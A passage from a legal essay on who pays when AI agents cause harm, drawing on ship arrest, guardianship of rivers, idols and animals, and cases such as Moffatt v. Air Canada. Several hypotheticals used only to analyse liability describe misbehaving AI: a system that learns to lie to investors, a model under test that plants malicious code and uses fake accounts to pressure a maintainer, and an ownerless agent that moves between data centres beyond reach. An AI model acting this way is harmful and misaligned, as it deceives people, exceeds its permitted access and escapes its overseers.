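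Owners have also limited their losses by dividing the ownership of their fleets. Traditionally, a claimant could arrest only the ship involved in the accident. A 1952 convention, in force in 77 countries by Corcione's count, also allows the arrest of a sister ship, another ship with the same owner. The British government used sister-ship arrest after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled its oil off Cornwall in 1967. The tanker's owner asked a New York court to cap its liability at $50, the value of a surviving lifeboat. But the British had another of its tankers, the Lake Palourde, arrested when it called at Singapore. The owner eventually paid £3 million, which Britain and France shared.

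If each tanker had belonged to its own company, there would have been no sister ship to arrest. Single-ship companies are now common, and in 1988 the English Court of Appeal refused to treat ships as sisters merely because the same people controlled the companies that owned them. By contrast, South African courts have been able since 1983 to arrest an "associated ship" that belongs to a different company under the same control.

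Compulsory insurance makes it less important which company owns which assets. After the Torrey Canyon spill, governments agreed in 1969 on a convention that requires large oil tankers to carry insurance and lets pollution victims claim directly from the insurer. This right matters because shipping insurers often promise only to reimburse an owner who has already paid the victim. In 1990 the House of Lords held that, under such a policy, the insurer of a bankrupt shipowner owed the victims nothing. An insurance requirement for AI agents could fail in the same way if victims could not claim directly from the insurer.

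### Arresting software

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues apply ship law to AI agents whose owners are dead or untraceable. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They suggest the law could let the victim sue the agent, so that a court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

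Ship law shows that a court can hear a claim against a thing whose owner never appears, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI agent's victim would be paid. A ship is worth millions, has a second-hand market and must eventually enter a port. An agent may be one of thousands of identical copies, and it can move to a data centre in another country within minutes. If it runs on a freely available model, selling the arrested copy would raise little money.

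A deeper problem is that the agent Leibo and colleagues describe has no owner who wants it back. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner because the ship earns nothing in custody, so the owner comes to court and posts security. With an ownerless agent, the victim would be left with whatever the court could sell or seize, which is likely to be least when software has no owner.

A court would therefore do better to look for money. In 2020 the US government brought an action in rem against about 69,370 bitcoins that a hacker had stolen from Silk Road, an online drug market. But it got them because the hacker agreed to give them up. If the agent alone held the secret key to its wallet, no one else could carry out a judge's order to transfer the coins. A court would have a better chance if an exchange held them, because it could order the exchange to make the transfer.

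An agent that rents servers also needs an account with a computing company, and that company is probably the nearest equivalent to a harbour. A court could order the company to suspend the account, which would stop that copy of the agent, and to hand over any prepaid credit. The credit might be only a few hundred dollars, but the payment records could be more useful to the victim because they might identify a person behind the agent who could be sued in the ordinary way.

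The closest substitute for a ship is a deposit that someone pays to a bank or public registry before the agent starts work. It stays in one place and its value is known. Anonymous operators would have little reason to pay it. Countries in the oil pollution convention deal with the same problem by keeping uninsured tankers out of their ports, and governments could similarly forbid banks and computing companies to serve agents that have no deposit. Such a rule would still miss agents running on private hardware.

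None of these measures requires a cap on what developers and deployers owe. A legislature could copy the arrest of ships without copying the 1851 Act, which would give victims a source of payment in addition to their existing claims. If it also copied the Act, a deployer's liability might shrink to the agent's value after the accident, which would be almost nothing if the agent had just lost all its money.

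## How guardians exercise standing for rivers, deities and animals

Legal systems that give rights to rivers and gods rely on guardians. A shipowner usually comes to court to get the ship back, but rivers and gods have no owner with a similar reason to appear. The law therefore names a holder of rights, appoints people to act for it, and sometimes gives it money.

### Stone's polluted stream

Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, proposed guardians for forests, rivers and other natural objects. Stone answered the objection that streams cannot speak by arguing that companies and infants cannot speak in court either, and that lawyers speak for them. Stone held that something has legal rights only if it can bring a lawsuit, the court considers its injury, and the remedy benefits it.

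In one of Stone's examples, a polluter does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, but the landowners who sue have lost only $3,000. If cleaner equipment would cost, say, $5,000 a year, the polluter saves money by paying the landowners and continuing to pollute. None of that money repairs the stream. If a guardian could sue for the stream's own losses, the equipment would be cheaper than paying damages.

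Stone wanted such damages to go into a trust fund controlled by the guardian. The fund might also pay for harm that nature does to people, such as crops lost in a flood, although Stone wondered whether the river, the mountains or the snow would be responsible. A footnote lists computers among other things that might one day hold rights.

When the article appeared, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was suing to stop a Disney resort in a California valley. The US Supreme Court ruled against the club in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) because it had not claimed that its members used the valley. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, Justice Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley itself should have standing. Douglas also pointed out that ships were already parties to lawsuits. The club then amended its complaint to say that its members visited the valley, so the suit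 could proceed without the valley having standing. Disney never built the resort.

### The Mullick family's idol

Indian courts used guardians for Hindu idols long before Stone wrote. Mutty Lal Mullick of Calcutta set up a family idol before his death in 1846 and left money for its worship. His three grandsons later took yearly turns looking after it. In 1917 one of them wanted to move the idol to his house for his turn, and a brother objected, citing an 1888 deed that dedicated a hall to the idol and forbade its removal.

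The dispute reached the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British India. Lord Shaw (1925), in *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, called the idol a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued. The Privy Council rejected a lawyer's argument that the idol was family property. When pressed, the lawyer had accepted that its owner could have thrown it into a river. The Privy Council held that the family had to respect the idol's will about its location, as expressed by its manager, called a shebait.

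The quarrelling brothers were the idol's managers, and each was arguing for his own rights. The Privy Council therefore sent the case back to Calcutta so that the court there could appoint a disinterested person to speak for the idol.

Many idols own property, so they can pay what they owe. India's Supreme Court held in 1969 that the state could tax an idol through its managers. In 2019, the same court decided the dispute between Hindus and Muslims over a religious site at Ayodhya. It accepted the deity Ram as a legal person but refused to make the land one, partly because that would have defeated everyone else's claims to the site.

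### The Whanganui River's two guardians

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled long-standing Māori claims over the Whanganui River. It made the river and its tributaries a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Two guardians, who together form an office called Te Pou Tupua, act in its name. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other, each for a three-year term.

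The guardians speak for the river, take part in planning decisions that affect it, and act as landowner for much of the riverbed that the government used to own. They cannot sell or mortgage that land. The river does not own its water, and nobody needs the guardians' consent to use it. When the guardians do consent to a project, the planning authority must still consider the project's effect on the river. This partly answers Stone's worry that whoever holds the right to object might sell it. The NZ Herald reported that the first practical tests were the removal of some power lines and a change to the plans for a cycle bridge.

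The river also has a fund, and the government contributed NZ$30 million to it. The guardians must distribute that contribution through competitive grants for the river's health and well-being. They have more freedom with the income it earns and with other donations, but the Act doesn't reserve any of the money for people the river harms.

The two individuals are not personally liable for what they do in good faith as guardians. Their office is responsible for the river's liabilities, with some exceptions. For example, the river is not liable for contamination that dates from the government's time as owner, or for structures that already stood on the riverbed. The government keeps any liability it already had for these. A legislature that transferred ownership of an AI agent from a company to the agent itself could copy this rule to stop the company from using the transfer to escape claims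 over its earlier conduct.

The Act also excludes the river's liability for public access, including navigation, without assigning that liability to anyone else. This could leave a small liability gap, but it matters less in practice because New Zealand's public accident scheme compensates injured people regardless of fault and generally bars them from suing for compensation.

If the guardians cannot meet a liability connected with the riverbed, they must notify two government ministers and the trustees of the local iwi. The ministers and trustees must consider proposals for paying it, but the Act does not oblige them to help, so someone could win a claim against the river and still go unpaid.

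### The Ganges, the Yamuna and the cost of floods

On 20 March 2017, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be legal persons. Law Web's *Whether Ganga and Yamuna Rivers are juristic person?* (2017) reprints the judgment. Relying on the idol cases, the judges gave the rivers the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person". They appointed three guardians: the director of a national programme to clean up the Ganges, the state's chief secretary (its most senior civil servant) and the state's chief lawyer. The judges created no fund and did not say whether the guardians would have to pay the rivers' debts.

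The Uttarakhand government appealed to the Supreme Court, asking whether flood victims could sue the chief secretary for damages and whether the state would have to pay, according to NDTV's *Uttarakhand Government Challenges Human Status Of Ganga, Yamuna, Moves Supreme Court*. It also objected that the rivers cross several states and that nobody in the case had asked the court to make them persons. Meanwhile, an interviewee recalls in Right Now's *Could giving rights to rivers be the next step forward*, a citizen had reported to the police that the Ganges had been murdered, arguing that pollution had killed parts of it.

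India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 7 July 2017. The order, quoted in *Aren't Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?* (Krishna, 2017), is one sentence long and gives no reasons, so it is not evidence that the judges accepted the argument about floods.

Uttarakhand feared that legal personhood would expose the river's guardians to new claims, whereas the usual worry about AI is that personhood would block claims against developers. Either could happen if a court or legislature creates a legal person without saying who pays its debts.

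Colombia and Spain have used the same model to fight pollution. In 2016 Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the Atrato River as a holder of rights after illegal gold mining had polluted it with mercury. The government and riverside communities share guardianship, but illegal mining continued for years afterwards. In 2022 Spain gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon damaged by farm run-off, and allowed anyone to sue in its name. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2024. There is little evidence so far that the new status has made either body of water cleaner. O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones (2018), in *Creating legal rights for rivers*, compared Australia, New Zealand and India and found that legal personality is useful only if the rights can be enforced in practice.

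### Animals in court

Animals have lost most of their cases in the United States but won two in Argentina. Most of the cases below concern habeas corpus, a procedure that requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner.

| Case | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (US, 2004) | Restrict the Navy's sonar, on behalf of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises | Dismissed: the environmental statutes did not let animals sue |
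| *Naruto v. Slater* (US, 2018) | Copyright damages for a macaque that photographed itself | Dismissed: the Copyright Act did not let animals sue |
| Happy, an elephant (New York, 2022) | Habeas corpus, and a move from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary | Refused 5–2: habeas corpus protects only human beings |
| Five elephants (Colorado, 2025) | Habeas corpus, and a move from a zoo to a sanctuary | Refused 6–0: an elephant is not a "person" under the state's statute |
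| Sandra, an orangutan (Buenos Aires, 2014–15) | Release from the city zoo | Judges recognised her as a holder of rights and ordered better conditions |
| Cecilia, a chimpanzee (Mendoza, 2016) | Habeas corpus, and release from the city zoo | Granted: the judge ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil |

In the whales' case, the federal appeals court said that nothing in the Constitution prevents Congress from letting animals sue, just as it lets companies and ships sue. But Congress had not done so in the statutes at issue. On that reasoning, Congress could probably let AI agents sue too, although each agent would still have to show a concrete injury.

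*Naruto* shows what can go wrong with a self-appointed guardian. The animal rights group PETA sued the photographer David Slater, whose camera the macaque had used to take pictures. PETA sued as the macaque's "next friend", meaning someone who sues for a party that cannot. PETA and Slater then reached a settlement to which the macaque was not a party, and Slater agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities protecting macaques. The judges refused to dismiss the appeal, doubted that PETA had any significant relationship with the macaque, and suggested that PETA was using him to serve its own goals.

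In Happy's case, the majority worried that a ruling for the elephant would disrupt farming, pet ownership and medical research. It also noted that her lawyers were asking only for a different kind of confinement, not for her freedom. The judge in Cecilia's case avoided the first problem by saying that animals should have rights suited to their species rather than the full set of human rights. Cecilia moved to Brazil in 2017, and Sandra went to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019.

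None of these rulings decided who pays when an animal hurts someone.

### Whether rights require duties

Courts that reject animal personhood often argue that animals cannot bear legal duties. A New York appeals court relied on this argument in 2014 when it refused habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Tommy, and the majority in Happy's case repeated it. Eugene Fahey, a judge on New York's highest court, had objected in 2018 that infants and people in comas cannot bear duties either, and that nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant.

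The usual reply is that humans as a group can bear duties, even if some individuals cannot. This may justify treating infants differently from chimpanzees, but it doesn't explain why an idol or a river can be a legal person.

Part of the dispute is whether a legal person must be capable of both rights and duties or just one of them. The 2014 court cited a legal dictionary that quoted a textbook's definition of a person as a being capable of "rights and duties". The chimpanzee's lawyers later discovered that the textbook's wording was "rights or duties", and the dictionary's editor agreed to correct the quotation. The Uttarakhand judgment quotes definitions of both kinds. "Or" fits better with Hohfeld's point that a right corresponds to someone else's duty, since a baby's right not to be injured depends on other people's duties, not the baby's.

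Existing law also lets one person perform another's duties. New Zealand's Act requires the river's guardians to perform its duties, and directors do the same for a company. An elephant's guardian could do so too if a legislature provided for it. An elephant's inability to perform duties is therefore more a reason to appoint a guardian than a reason to deny the elephant rights.

An AI agent would do better than an elephant on New York's test because it can read a contract and often comply with it, but it would still need money to pay damages for a breach.

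### The keeper pays

When an animal hurts someone, the law has long made its keeper pay, which does not require the animal to be a legal person. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant in London, and the elephant knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The English High Court held the circus strictly liable even though the elephant was well trained, because the law classed elephants as a dangerous species.

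English law usually holds keepers of dogs and other domestic animals strictly liable only if they knew the animal had a dangerous trait. French law is stricter and makes the owner or user of any animal liable for the damage it does, even if it has escaped.

A legislature could apply either approach to AI agents. If it treated them like elephants, the café owner whose agent ordered the wrong descaler would be liable for its first mistake. If it treated them like dogs, she would be liable only if she knew about the fault. A developer that had seen the same mistake in testing would often know more than she did. The developer's position also depends on how it supplies the agent. If it sells a copy and keeps no control over it, it resembles a dog breeder, who is not covered by the keeper rules. If it runs the agent on its own servers and can change it overnight, it looks much more like a keeper.

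Under English law, someone who gives up an animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over (Animals Act 1971). A similar rule would stop a deployer from escaping liability by abandoning an agent that was still running. It would help less if the deployer had died or could not be traced.

Older law sometimes punished the object that caused a death. Stone recounts that a law of King Alfred's gave a tree that had killed a man to the man's family. In medieval England, an object that caused a death became a "deodand", which the Crown could claim. By the 1840s, juries were declaring railway engines deodands after fatal accidents. In 1846, Parliament abolished the practice and let the families of people killed in accidents sue whoever was at fault, so the claim was now against the railway company rather than the engine.

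### Choosing a guardian for an AI agent

Leibo and colleagues use the Whanganui River as a model for duties that people might owe to an AI. They imagine an AI trained on a dead matriarch's diaries and messages, which her family consults for so long that her great-grandchildren come to see it as an ancestor. The river is an imperfect model for this, because the New Zealand Act that made it a legal person gives it liabilities as well as rights.

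Unlike a river, an AI agent can state its own position in a lawsuit. But a developer could retrain it to state a different one, so a court would still have reason to appoint an independent guardian. The obvious guardian would be the developer or deployer, which would understand the agent best but would often be a defendant in the same lawsuit. As guardian, it could admit that the agent was at fault, let the agent's small fund pay, and argue that the victim had already identified the wrongdoer. The Privy Council required a disinterested representative in the Mullick case because of a similar conflict of interest.

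Immunity for guardians could do more damage if it were extended to AI deployers. New Zealand's immunity covers two people who did not create the river and do not run it for profit. If a statute made deployers the guardians of their own agents and gave deployers the same immunity, a deployer could profit from an agent and owe nothing for honest carelessness in supervising it. This would shield the deployer from liability even if the agent had no limited liability.

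## What happens today when an AI agent causes harm

Anyone harmed by an AI agent today has to find a human or a company to sue. A hypothetical case shows where that can fail.

Three accountants in Leeds move out of their office and tell their AI agent to update the firm's online listings. The agent does so, but for reasons nobody knows, it also reports the bakery downstairs to a map service as permanently closed. Nadia, who owns the bakery, loses £40,000 of trade before she finds out why customers have stopped coming. The accountants bought the agent from a software company, which built it on a large developer's model.

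### The bakery's claim in contract and negligence

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects businesses that supply and use AI to divide the risk mainly by contract, according to *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the taskforce's July 2026 statement. This does not help Nadia, who has no contract with the accountants, the software company or the developer. Their contracts with each other would matter only after she had won her claim. For example, if the software company had to pay her, it would want the developer to share the cost, but the developer's terms might rule that out.

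In negligence, Nadia would first have to prove that a defendant owed her a duty of care. She would probably fail because she lost only money, and English courts rarely make people compensate strangers for purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from work it could not start. Exceptions to this rule mostly involve defendants who accepted responsibility towards the claimant, and the accountants had never dealt with Nadia. She would face the same obstacle if a human clerk had made the mistake.

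A false statement that damages a business can also be a wrong in itself, called malicious falsehood. But Nadia would have to prove malice, and none of the accountants knew about the report.

If a court did recognise a duty to people in Nadia's position, the accountants would be the easiest to hold liable. The taskforce thinks professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent. The software company might be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the agent made harmful errors that users would struggle to spot. The taskforce adds that a company is more likely to have taken on a duty if it sends out updates to fix risks. A&O Shearman finds this surprising because it seems to penalise companies for making their software safer, but notes that failing to send the updates could itself be careless.

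The developer would be the hardest to sue. A general-purpose model has so many uses that Nadia would struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen this one. The taskforce accepts that a developer could be liable in rare cases where it releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm.

All three defendants might argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) tests this argument on a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and then injures a baby while cleaning. No one can tell whether it mistook the baby for rubbish or decided that the house would stay cleaner without him. But under the law, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, however unlikely it was and however it came about. Injury to a child is an obvious risk with a robot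 that moves around a home.

The makers' better defence is that they were careful. If they took all reasonable precautions, they did not breach their duty, and the family's negligence claim fails even though the injury was foreseeable.

### Proving what went wrong

Nadia would also have to show that her loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is fairly simple against the accountants, because anyone who read the agent's list of changes would have noticed the bakery. Against the software company, she would need to show that better testing would have prevented the report, which would probably require knowing why the agent made it.

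The Law Commission expects such claims to require expensive experts, who may be unable to get the technical details because those details are trade secrets. Any of several companies may also be at fault. One may have prepared the training data, another trained the model, a third adapted it and a fourth built the software around it, perhaps in four countries. An investigation could easily cost more than the £40,000 that Nadia lost.

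English law gives victims some help in proving what caused their harm. If a defendant failed to keep records of what its agent did, the court can draw conclusions in the victim's favour. Experts can rerun the agent with different instructions or safeguards and see whether it makes the same mistake. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not establish which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. But courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury cases, so it would not help a bakery that lost customers.

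### Product liability, vicarious liability and an empty bank account

Under product liability law, Nadia would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still lose because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies only to death, injury and damage to private property, not to a business's lost trade. The Act also probably does not cover pure software, whereas the European Union's new product liability rules count software as a product.

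She could not hold the accountants vicariously liable for the agent either, because the agent is not a legal person that could itself be liable. English law sometimes achieves a similar result by imposing duties that cannot be delegated. A hospital owes its patients such a duty, so the taskforce thinks it could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought, even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The hospital would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. This approach does not require the tool to be a legal person, but it protects only people to whom the defendant already owes a special duty, such as patients and employees.

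Nadia might win her claim and still not recover her full loss. If the accountants trade through a limited company that has £5,000 and no insurance for this kind of claim, she will recover £5,000 at most. The Law Commission warns that uncertainty about the law can make insurance hard to get. If an anonymous operator had been running the agent, she might have had nobody to sue.

### Chatbots as products and companies as agents

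American courts have been more willing than the English taskforce to treat software as a product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which makes a chatbot app, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the app heavily. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character.AI argued that product liability did not apply because its app was software, not a tangible good.

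In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. In the order, which Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about flaws in the app itself, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" that users found there. Garcia could also sue Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and that the model made the app defective. The judge observed in a footnote that the chatbot was not a "person" with constitutional rights. This did not weaken Garcia's claims, because she was suing the companies behind it.

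The ruling came before any trial, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The law professor Eric Goldman warned at the time, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early victories like this one might offer false hope. No jury went on to decide whether the app was defective, because the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle the case along with several similar lawsuits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

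*Garcia* suggests that an American Nadia could sue the developer as the maker of a component, but American product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Pearson's *Whodunit?* cites the 2024 ruling as authority that Workday could be liable for discrimination by its hiring tools. The judge reasoned that the employers had allegedly given Workday the job of screening applicants, which could make it their agent under anti-discrimination law. The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, a company with money and insurers, not its software. Mobley could therefore sue the supplier of an AI system directly, even though it was the employers who used it. But the ruling depends on statutes about discrimination at work,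 so it would not help a business harmed by an AI agent.

### Four gaps

People use "liability gap" for several different problems. The Law Commission uses it for cases in which no human or company is legally liable for what an AI system did. Others use it for cases in which an injured person goes unpaid because they cannot prove their claim or the defendant has no money, or in which they are paid in full but no one deserves blame.

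| Gap | In the bakery case | Could an AI person fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is legally responsible | Everyone took reasonable care, or owed Nadia no duty | Yes, if the law made the agent itself liable |
| Nobody can prove who is responsible | The fault could lie in the model, the software or the instructions | Partly: Nadia could sue the agent without choosing between the companies, but would still have to prove what it did |
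| The responsible party cannot pay | The accountants' company is insolvent | Only if the agent had money or insurance |
| Nobody is morally to blame | No one meant the bakery harm or could reasonably have prevented it | Not unless the agent itself could deserve blame |

Many of the gaps in liability for harm caused by AI agents have little to do with AI. A victim of any kind of harm may go uncompensated because the person who caused it was careful and so owes nothing, or was careless but has gone bankrupt. The Law Commission makes a similar point, and says the important question is whether a particular gap is unacceptable given the purpose of liability.

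AI adds a problem with vicarious liability. An employer pays for a clerk's carelessness even if it supervised the clerk perfectly, but if an AI agent makes the same mistake under perfect supervision, there may be no one who is liable. Making the agent a legal person could close this gap, as it could for the café's customer, but a court would still need a standard for judging the agent. The Law Commission asks whether a reasonable human professional is the right comparison for a system that is much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

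A legislature could get the same result more simply by making deployers answer for their agents as they do for their staff.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known version of the idea comes from a philosophy paper, *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. When a machine works as its manual describes, the operator accepted the results by switching it on and is responsible for them. When it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules in response to events that neither the operator nor the manufacturer chose, so neither has enough control over it to be fairly held responsible.

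One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns how people move around the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great financial cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will perform well in the long run, but it cannot predict or rule out individual mistakes, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

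Matthias's argument is much stronger about blame than about compensation. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often makes people pay for harm they could not control. In *Behrens*, for example, a circus had to pay for harm caused by its well-trained elephant. Matthias also acknowledged that when nobody is at fault, society can spread the cost through taxes and insurance, and that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without proper warnings.

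His concern applies more to criminal law, because most crimes require a guilty state of mind. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without human review. The system learns that it makes more sales when it lies. Under the relevant English offence, prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew about the false statements or unreasonably took a risk it was aware of. If they could not, there would be no crime, even though the system had deceived investors.

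A legislature could make such a system a legal person and let courts convict it, but it would also need a way to punish the system. Alexander and Caviola (2026) suggest that courts could take an AI agent's assets or cut off its access to computing power, and that this might influence an agent with goals of its own even if it felt nothing. They add that much more research is needed to find out. Even if these penalties deterred the agent, they would not show that it deserved blame.

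### Whether autonomy defeats existing law

The usual reply to claims of legal gaps is that the law can assign the risk to a human or a company. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without special legislation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, lists strict, vicarious and product liability as ways to hold people accountable without making AI a legal person. However, the taskforce reads English law as ruling out vicarious liability for an AI. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose banning AI personhood, also think existing law can handle today's language models, possibly through strict liability.

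Suppose Parliament made deployers strictly liable for all losses their agents cause, including financial ones, and required them to carry insurance. Nadia would have to prove only that the accountants' agent reported her bakery and that this cost her £40,000. Their insurer would then pay, without anyone having to explain why the agent made the report.

Such a law would be expensive for deployers. Judges limit claims for financial loss partly because a single mistake can cost a great many people money, and an agent that acts thousands of times a day could increase those losses. Small firms would also pay for errors they could not have prevented. Pearson would instead protect people who use AI from liability for ordinary negligence, which he thinks would encourage AI companies to filter out careless uses. Under that rule, Nadia could not hold her easiest defendant liable for ordinary negligence.

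Others think existing law fails because an AI's autonomy shields the people behind it from liability. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates a team of smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user did not copy anything, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it, and each of these is a possible defence under American copyright law. The developer can argue that its agent has many lawful uses, and the agents themselves cannot be sued.

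This is a serious problem for rules that depend on what a human did, knew or could supervise, but it does not defeat a rule that makes the deployer pay regardless. Mukherjee and Chang don't propose making AI a legal person either. They want courts to treat an agent's goals, ability to predict consequences and safety features as evidence about the choices of the people who built and used it.

Existing liability law is harder to apply when nobody can trace the harm. Baeyaert notes that it often assumes a clear chain of causation and a defendant whom the victim can identify, and that a decentralised network of AI systems may provide neither. The taskforce also accepts that, as agents become more autonomous, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the law further. Legal personhood would not solve the tracing problem, because a victim who cannot tell which agent harmed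 her still cannot sue it. She would need a register of agents and their operators, which a government could set up without making the agents legal persons.

### If a safety test goes wrong

An agent could also harm a stranger while it is still being tested. Suppose a government institute is testing how well a developer's model can hack, and the model submits malicious code to a real software project. It also creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who accepts the code. The code then wipes the customer records of a business that uses the software.

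The institute would be the obvious defendant because it deployed the model. If it had given the model internet access and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, it would struggle to argue that an attack on an outsider was unforeseeable. It could also afford to pay, because it is part of the government.

The case against the developer would be harder, but perhaps not as hard as Nadia's. A company that supplies a model for a hacking test knows much more about how the customer will use it than one that sells a general-purpose model to the public. The developer's contract with the institute might determine which of them ultimately paid, but it could not remove the victim's right to sue either one.

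The business would still have to prove that one of them owed it a duty, and a court might class the lost records as purely financial loss. Making the model a legal person would give the business another defendant, but that defendant would have no money unless somebody had provided it.

A second accident of this kind would be easier to litigate. If the institute had published an account of the first, any tester that later ran the same model with the same access would have had a warning.

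## How companies try to shift blame onto an AI system or its user

No AI system is a legal person, yet companies already try to shift responsibility for harm to their AI systems or to the people who use them. Some argue in court that the AI was separate from the company, and many more write contracts that make the customer bear the loss. The person closest to the machine can also end up being blamed, even if no one planned it.

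### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked up flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website after the death of a grandmother. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and according to its chatbot, Moffatt could pay full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But a page linked from the chatbot's answer explained that Air Canada did not give the reduction after a passenger had travelled. Moffatt flew and then applied for the money. The airline admitted, according to Business Law Today, that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but still refused to pay.

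Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. Low (2024), in an email to other lawyers, quotes the central passage of the decision. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives including a chatbot". The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

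Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal found that Air Canada had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

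The tribunal used the phrase "separate legal entity" to describe what Air Canada's position implied, but many summaries, including Mondaq's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, attribute that argument to the airline itself. The airline's actual argument was weaker because it would also have excused Air Canada if a human in a call centre had given the wrong answer, and companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers. So Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a legal person.

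The *Moffatt* decision does not bind other courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called its analysis of the problem rather superficial. But a German appeal court has since rejected a similar defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case against two celebrity doctors whose clinic's chatbot had falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and ordered an end to the false claims, though it allowed a further appeal. California has gone further, with a statute that bars defendants from using the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

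### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In China, a company benefited from the rule that an AI is not a legal person. In June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it offered him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

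The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) dates the ruling to 29 December 2025, although other accounts date it to January. The court held that an AI lacks the legal capacity to make a promise, and that the promise was not the developer's either, because the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make one. On the false information, the judges treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault and actual harm, and he proved neither. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the judges also warned that strict liability could hold back innovation.

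The finding about authority probably mattered more than the one about personhood. The café owner's agent was not a legal person either, but she had to pay for the descaler because she had set the agent up to buy stock. If the chatbot had been a legal person, Liang might have had a valid claim to 100,000 yuan against a defendant with no money. To make the developer pay, he would still have had to show that the chatbot had acted with the developer's authority.

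The two chatbot cases can be reconciled on their facts. Air Canada's chatbot answered a customer's question about the airline's own fares, and the customer lost money by relying on the answer. The chatbot Liang used gave him information about a third party, a university, and he suffered no loss that the court would recognise.

### Terms that leave the loss with the customer

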